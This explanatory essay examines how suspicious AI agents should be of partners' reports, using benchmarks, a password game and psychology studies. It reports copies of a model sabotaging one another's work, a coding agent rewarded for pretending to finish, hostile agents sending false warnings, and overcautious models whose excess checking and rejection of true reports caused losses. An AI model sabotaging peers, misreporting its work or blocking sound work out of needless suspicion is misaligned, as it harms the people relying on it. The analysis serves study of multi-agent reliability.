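Other tests had some value, but less than they cost. In one scenario, a team working with an archive could pay 0.30 to test a junior source. The test reduced the expected cost of later decisions by only 0.046, but six of the seven models bought it. Buying it raised the expected total cost from 10.009 to 10.262, about 2.5%.

Many of the wrong choices were likewise only slightly worse than the best one, at least at the costs the researchers set. They measured how much more each choice cost than the best one, as a share of the gap between the best and worst choices. The average ranged from 0.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

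Several models also missed chances to learn about a partner through ordinary work. In 15 scenarios, the best first choice had a slightly higher immediate cost but revealed information that was useful later. In one, a model could follow one adviser's route or reserve the routes of two advisers. Reserving both had a lower immediate cost (1.837 versus 1.860), but it revealed only whether at least one route had worked. Following one adviser showed whether that adviser was reliable, which reduced the expected total cost from 9.282 to 8.681. Claude Sonnet 5 chose the lower immediate cost in 14 of the 15 scenarios, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in all of them.

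Sonnet did much better when it could get the same kind of information through an explicit audit. In seven matched pairs of scenarios, it bought the worthwhile audit every time but never chose the ordinary work that would have taught it as much. A designer who counted only how often Sonnet bought audits might think it was good at learning about its partners.

The models made a similar mistake when deciding whom to help. In an assembly task, they could improve the work of one of two partners. Helping the weaker partner would raise its success rate more, but helping the stronger one would give the whole project a lower expected cost (12.4 instead of 14.3). Claude Sonnet 5 helped the weaker partner. Similarly, the least reliable report isn't always the best one to check, because it may have little effect on what happens next.

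### Supplying the probabilities

A model might choose badly because it miscalculates how reliable its partner is. To test this, the researchers repeated 24 of the scenarios, this time giving the models the exact probabilities at each step. Among 396 decisions where a model had the same history and gave a valid answer both times, 18 changed from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight and made five new ones. The researchers ran each version only once, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

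*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) found a much larger benefit in a simple game. One of three boxes held a prize, and a model could either choose a box immediately or first look inside one, which reduced the value of the prize. Telling Qwen3-8B the probability that each box held the prize raised the share of games it played perfectly from 23% to 94%.

The two experiments may be compatible. Qwen couldn't tell which box was most likely to hold the prize without being given the probabilities. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, the models could work out the probabilities from the rules, so supplying them added no information. A coordinating agent is usually closer to Qwen's position, because it can't work out the coding agent's error rate from the instructions.

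The benefit was also much smaller in more realistic tasks, where the probabilities were estimates. When Qwen could either answer a factual question or look it up first for a penalty, giving it estimates of its chance of being right raised its average score only from 0.283 to 0.293. In a programming task, a version trained without such estimates always tested a file's format before running its code, even when the penalty for running the code was small. A version trained with them adapted its choice to the penalties, but its average score rose only from 0.259 to 0.268.

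### When the costs are uncertain

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* can't show how well agents choose checks when they aren't told the rules and costs. In real work, a coordinating agent has to estimate how often the coding agent is wrong, how much harm a mistaken deletion would do and how many faults a row count would miss. A model could do well on the benchmark and still choose badly there because its estimates are wrong. The scenarios are also only three steps long, so they don't test how models manage a partner over months.

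Even experts find such costs hard to judge. De Rooij and colleagues found that most doctors said they wouldn't treat suspected tuberculosis unless its probability was at least 20% to 50%. The threshold calculated from the harms of the disease and the treatment is about 2% to 3%. One possible reason for the gap is that doctors consider a death caused by unnecessary treatment worse than one caused by a missed diagnosis. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about values, which more data would not settle. Similarly, a designer has to decide how bad it would be to lose a customer's records before an agent can calculate what a check is worth.

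Rough estimates are often good enough, as they were for deciding whether to act. Suppose deleting the old database would save 10 hours and a mistake would lose 100. If the chance of a false report is anywhere from 1.8% to 37%, the row count is worth at least an hour and a half. If it takes half an hour, the agent should do it without narrowing the range first.

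## What too much suspicion costs

A coordinating agent that doubts a report can lose much more than the half hour it spends on a check. It may reject true information, act too late, waste effort on partners that have done nothing wrong, make a partner behave worse, or never learn that a partner it distrusted was right. Some of these losses have already appeared. Agents with the vigilance harness ignored much of the good advice they received, a checklist of statistical flaws made some models rely less on valid figures, and models bought tests that were not worth their price.

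### Rejecting true reports

In the first section's example, a stern warning raised the share of false reports a judge caught by 34 percentage points, and raised the share of true reports it wrongly doubted by the same amount. Suppose 15% of reports are false, the coordinating agent's starting figure for the migration. In 1,000 reports, the warning then catches 51 more false reports and rejects 289 more true ones. The warning is worthwhile only if accepting a false report does at least 5.7 times as much harm as rejecting a true one. If only 2% of reports are false, accepting a false one has to do at least 49 times as much harm.

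Experience with suspects seems to have much the same effect as the warning. In *He's Guilty!*, Meissner and Kassin (2002) showed 44 police investigators from Florida and Ontario a video of eight suspects denying a crime. Four were guilty, but the investigators knew only that between a quarter and three quarters were lying. They were no more accurate than a comparison group of 40 students, half of whom had received some training, but they were more confident. Using signal detection analysis, Meissner and Kassin found that training and experience made people more inclined to judge a denial a lie, but no better at telling true denials from false ones.

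An investigator whose real suspects are mostly guilty has some reason to lean toward guilt, but the extra confidence is harder to defend. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) describe an earlier experiment with the same interviews, in which observers trained in the Reid technique, an interrogation method that includes signs for spotting liars, were more confident than untrained observers but less accurate.

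Suspicion can also produce evidence that seems to confirm it. In *Behavioral confirmation in the interrogation room*, neutral observers listened to recordings of interrogations and thought suspects sounded more defensive, and somewhat more guilty, when the interrogator had expected guilt. Interrogators who expected guilt behaved differently, and the suspects reacted to that behavior. Similarly, an agent could challenge a model like Llama 3.3 70B until the model withdrew a true report, then treat the retraction as proof that its suspicion was right.

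### Whether trusting people are easier to fool

Most people expect a suspicious person to be better at catching liars. Carter and Weber (2010), in *Not Pollyannas*, asked 46 business students which of two equally capable managers should interview job applicants after a spate of dishonesty, and 85% chose the less trusting one.

Carter and Weber measured how much 29 people trusted others in general and showed them eight simulated job interviews. In four of these, the applicant had told at least three substantial lies. The more trusting participants caught more of the liars (a correlation of 0.54) and were about as good as the others at recognising honest applicants. Carter and Weber suggest that trusting people take more risks and so learn more about what liars are like.

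When *A Registered Conceptual Replication and Extension of Carter and Weber (2010)* (Levine, Markowitz and colleagues, 2024) tested the finding again, general trust did not predict how accurately people detected lies. FORRT's *Not Pollyannas*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the attempt as failed. The original study found a correlation of 0.53 between trust and overall accuracy, but it had only 29 participants, so from sampling error alone the true correlation could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.2 to 0.75.

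Accounts of the replication differ on whether trusting people believed more of what they heard. The atlas entry quotes a finding that trust did not predict truth bias, while *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments* (2025) describes the same replication as finding that it did. That paper's own three studies, with 679 participants, found no link between general trust and the number of statements people judged true. In the first study, trusting people expected fewer others to lie to them (a correlation of −0.52), but they were no more likely to accept 37 uncertain claims, such as "Drinking alcohol decreases core body temperature". These claims had no speaker who might have a motive to lie, so the result may not apply to reports from a colleague.

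Neither a trusting nor a suspicious disposition therefore seems to make people better at detecting lies.

### Never finding out that a reporter was right

Carter and Weber's suggestion that people learn by trusting has better support than their main result. People usually find out whether a stranger deserved their trust only if they gave it. *Why So Cynical?* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2010) tested whether this lack of feedback keeps people too cynical.

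PsyBlog's *The Trust Gap* describes an experiment in which 120 participants each watched 56 short videos of strangers and decided, for each one, whether to hand over €7.50. Handing it over raised the pot to €30, and the stranger could return half or keep everything. Participants expected 52% of the strangers to share, but 80% did.

Some participants learned what a stranger had decided only if they had trusted that stranger, as in ordinary life. Others learned it every time. This second group raised their estimate to 71%, handed over the money in 70% of cases, and were less cynical than both the first group and a group that got no feedback. Offering people money for accurate estimates did not remove the cynicism.

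The mistake cost participants who kept their €7.50 an average of €4.50 each. Those who handed it over got back either €15 or nothing, so trusting was worthwhile on average if more than half of the strangers would share. The true rate was 80%, so handing over the money returned €12 on average.

An agent that keeps track records can also be too suspicious, because it may never again consult a reliable reporter whose first result was bad luck. Too much trust doesn't last, because a reporter that starts with a lucky success keeps getting work, and its later errors will lower the agent's estimate of its reliability.

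The coordinating agent can escape this trap by rerunning the tests after it rejects a report and recording when the report was right, which lets the coding agent's score recover. If it gives the job to another agent instead, it learns nothing about the first one. It should therefore include some rejected reports in its random checks, even though the results of those checks come too late to change its decisions.

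### Partners who behave worse under control

In 2006, the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld reported an experiment in which one player chose how much effort to make on another player's behalf. The other player could set a minimum beforehand or leave the choice open. On average, people made less effort when the other player set a minimum, apparently because they felt mistrusted. Falk and Kosfeld called this a hidden cost of control.

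In *Hidden costs of control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011) repeated the experiment four times with 476 students. They also found that control made people less willing to help, but the loss was usually too small to cancel the benefit of the minimum. In a further experiment, 228 people received a flat fee whatever they chose, and the loss outweighed the benefit. People may therefore exaggerate how badly they would react to control when their choice doesn't affect their pay.

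None of these studies tested a language model, so designers can learn little about such models from them. A model that has learned from human writing might still react to distrust as people do.

Too much suspicion could also make a reporter that responds to rewards behave worse by changing its incentives. If the coding agent gets a reward whenever the coordinating agent accepts its report, its incentive to finish the job, instead of pretending to, depends on how much more often the coordinating agent accepts true reports than false ones.

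| How suspicious the recipient is | True reports accepted | False reports accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the stern warning | 84% | 50% | 34 points |
| After the stern warning | 50% | 16% | 34 points |
| More suspicious still | 16% | 2% | 14 points |

The recipient is equally good at telling true reports from false ones in all three rows. The warning reduces the gain from lying and the gain from honest work by the same amount. With even more suspicion, the coding agent gains little from doing the job properly, because the coordinating agent will probably reject its report anyway.

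Suspicion can also turn a misunderstanding into a fight. Anthropic gave three copies of a model the job of rewriting the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, the copies quickly and wrongly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another's work. Some groups made peace once the agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions, and 98% of the groups using Mythos 5 ended in a truce. The instructions would have caused trouble even among trusting agents, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage came from suspicion.

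### A game that punishes hesitation

Chen's password game shows several ways suspicion can hurt agents. Four agents each know the answer to one of four arithmetic puzzles, and together the answers form a password. In each round an agent can pass, pay a coin to check another agent's puzzle, or volunteer a password. The right password frees every surviving agent, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game kills one agent at random. Agents start with four coins and score whatever they have left if they escape. Checking therefore uses up a coin that could have counted toward the agent's score and a turn it could have used to volunteer.

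The agents never see one another's answers, only the names of those who endorse each answer. They can discover the scripted partner's mistakes only when endorsements conflict or a volunteer dies.

Some models check more than others no matter what their partners do, so Chen measured trust by comparing each model with a version of itself with no memory of earlier games. The table gives the average number of checks per game.

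| Model | No memory | Partner always right | Partner wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The first four models made about 60% to 85% fewer checks with a reliable partner. GPT-5.4 mini's reduction was small, and Chen's text and appendix are inconsistent about whether it was statistically significant.

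One early mistake reduced this trust in the partner, even after ten correct games. Gemini 3.1 Pro went back to checking about as often as it would with no memory. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 kept part of the reduction in checking.

Some of the renewed suspicion fell on teammates that had done nothing wrong. By a rough calculation from Chen's averages, about a third of the checks GPT-5.1 added, compared with games where the partner was always right, went to these teammates. The share was just over half for Opus 4.6 and nearly two thirds for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chen nonetheless classes GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as models that focus on the culprit, because they aimed a much larger share of their checks at it than their versions without memory did.

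The timing of mistakes mattered as well as their number. Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its later checks at the partner when it had failed in the first two games, but only 24% when it had failed in games one and five. For Opus 4.6, the figures were 53% and 37%. A simple count of nine correct games and two failures gives an estimated reliability of 77% in either case, and a method that discounts old results would give a slightly lower estimate when the second failure came in game five. Chen suggests that the models carry forward a short story about each partner, and that after two failures in a row, that story is that the partner is unreliable.

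The evidence for this pattern is mixed. Both Claude models made about as many checks when the failures came in the first two games as when they were spread out, so this difference in timing changed whom they checked but not how often. Both models checked more when the failures came in games four and five than when they were spread out (2.5 times per game instead of 2.3 for Opus 4.6, and 2.9 instead of 2.1 for Sonnet 4.6). But Opus 4.6 aimed only 27% of its checks at the partner when the failures came in those later games, although that average includes the three games before anything had gone wrong.

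Gemini 2.5 Flash, which checked most, had the lowest score in every version of the game. The next table combines Chen's survival rates with the causes of death for the versions in which the partner made mistakes.

| Model | Checks per game | Agents killed because nobody volunteered | Agents killed by a wrong password |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.9 | 10.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.7 | 12.3% | 4.1% |
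| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8 | 13.6% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2.9 | 19.9% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.3 | 21.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.6 | 55.6% | 0.6% |

Indecision caused 99% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's deaths. Its caution protected it from wrong passwords, which killed its agents far less often than any other model's. This was partly because its agents volunteered only about half as often as GPT-5.1's. But compared with GPT-5.1, Gemini lost about ten more agents to indecision for each one it saved from a wrong password.

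The result depends heavily on the game's rule about delay. If agents could have waited safely, Gemini 2.5 Flash might have had the best survival rate. The experiment also can't show that checking caused the indecision. GPT-5.4 mini and Sonnet 4.6 checked about equally often, yet GPT-5.4 mini lost many more agents, so the models must differ in other ways.

For the models between the two extremes, no single level of trust was best in every condition. With a reliable partner, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.79 coins per game and Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.08. When the partner failed twice early on, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 1.92 and Sonnet 4.6 only to 2.71. A designer who expects partners to fail often might prefer Sonnet 4.6, even though it scores lower with a reliable partner.

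Chen ran each version with failures only ten times per model, and the version with a reliable partner five times. The puzzles were sums with one- and two-digit numbers, and the partner followed a script instead of reacting to suspicion. The experiment is good evidence that models differ in how they extend and withdraw trust, but its figures are of little use for deciding how much a coding agent's colleagues should check its reports.

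### Ignoring the one agent that knows

A group can also make worse decisions by giving one member too little weight. Anthropic tested this with what psychologists call a hidden profile. Four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts known to all four favoured the worse option, but individual agents had further facts that should have settled the choice in favour of the better one.

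Groups using Mythos 5 gave the better option a majority in about 85% of episodes. Groups using the other models did so in 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Random voting by the four agents would have given the better option a majority in 31% of episodes, because some votes would tie. Anthropic ran 400 episodes for each model, so chance explains little of the gap.

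Distrust is only one possible cause. The agent with the decisive fact may never mention it, or may drop it once the others seem to agree. The votes alone don't show whether that agent stayed silent or spoke up and wasn't believed.

Anthropic contrasts this failure with its experiment on lying scouts, where agents believed a source they should have doubted. In both cases one agent contradicted several others. The right response was to discount the lying scout but give the agent with the decisive fact more weight than the rest of its group.

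Becoming equally suspicious of every report does not stop an agent from siding with the majority. Suppose three agents report that the migration is complete and a fourth reports that the invoices table is missing. If the coordinating agent starts with even odds and gives every report a likelihood ratio of 4, the odds that the migration is complete are 4 × 4 × 4 / 4, or 16 to 1. If it becomes more suspicious and lowers every ratio to 2, the odds fall to 2 × 2 × 2 / 2, or 4 to 1. It is less sure, but it still sides with the majority, as it would with any shared ratio above 1.

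The coordinating agent gets a better answer by asking what each report rests on.

| What the coordinating agent finds out | Calculation | Odds that the migration is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 × 4 × 4 / 4 | 16 to 1 |
| The fourth agent's reports are worthless | 4 × 4 × 4 / 1 | 64 to 1 |
| The other three all read one summary, and the fourth listed the tables itself | 4 / 20 | 1 to 5 |

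In the last row, the three reports count as one source and the fourth agent's direct evidence has a likelihood ratio of 20, so the fourth agent is probably right even though it disagrees with the other three. A rule that gave less weight to any report that contradicted the rest would have protected the coordinating agent from a lying scout, but it would also have led the agent to delete the customers' invoices.

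Anthropic points out that human institutions make trust conditional in this way. Courts, for example, discount testimony from people with an interest in the case but protect a lone witness. Better judgment can also reduce both failures. Mythos 5 was the strongest model in the group decisions and also coped well with a lying scout. For weaker models, a designer could have each agent write down what it knows and how it knows it before seeing the others' opinions. That would stop an early consensus from silencing the agent with the decisive fact, though the others would still have to believe that agent.

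### When suspicion is worth its cost

Some psychologists think people already balance the two kinds of error. Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) argue that people register lies unconsciously, and that this information reaches conscious judgment when missing a lie would do more harm than showing distrust. Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* reports a similar explanation for the cynicism of Fetchenhauer and Dunning's participants: people may underestimate others to avoid harmful mistakes. Underestimating others could be a good rule where betrayal is dangerous, but it was a poor one in a game where participants lost €7.50 if their trust was misplaced and gained the same amount if it was justified.

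Suspicion is much easier to justify when deleting the old database. With 15% of reports false, the stern warning was worthwhile only if accepting a false report did at least 5.7 times as much harm as rejecting a true one. In the opening example, a mistaken deletion loses 100 hours and an unnecessary refusal loses one, so the ratio is 100. For the user guide, the ratio is only 2, so the same suspicion would do more harm than good.

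The coordinating agent can therefore be cautious about an action without distrusting the agent that made the report. It can believe the coding agent enough to start the user guide, refuse to delete anything until it has counted the rows, and credit the coding agent if the count confirms its report. This avoids most of the harm of distrust, because the coordinating agent still uses the true report and the coding agent's record still improves.

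The risk of irreversible harm is a reason to wait only if waiting is safer. In Chen's game, nothing could undo the death of an agent that volunteered a wrong password, but agents that hesitated died more often. Delaying the deletion could also do irreversible harm if attackers were copying customer records from the old database.

High stakes can also be a reason to believe a report more readily. Suppose an unfamiliar agent warns just before the deletion that a table is missing. Looking into the warning takes half an hour, while ignoring a true one would lose 100 hours. The coordinating agent should pause if the warning has more than about a 0.5% chance of being right, even though it would need 99% confidence in the coding agent's report before deleting the database.

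A hostile agent could exploit this readiness by sending repeated false warnings, and 200 of them would waste as much time as the mistaken deletion. The coordinating agent should keep a record of each agent's warnings, as it does for other reports, and limit how much delay one source can cause, even if it uses several names.
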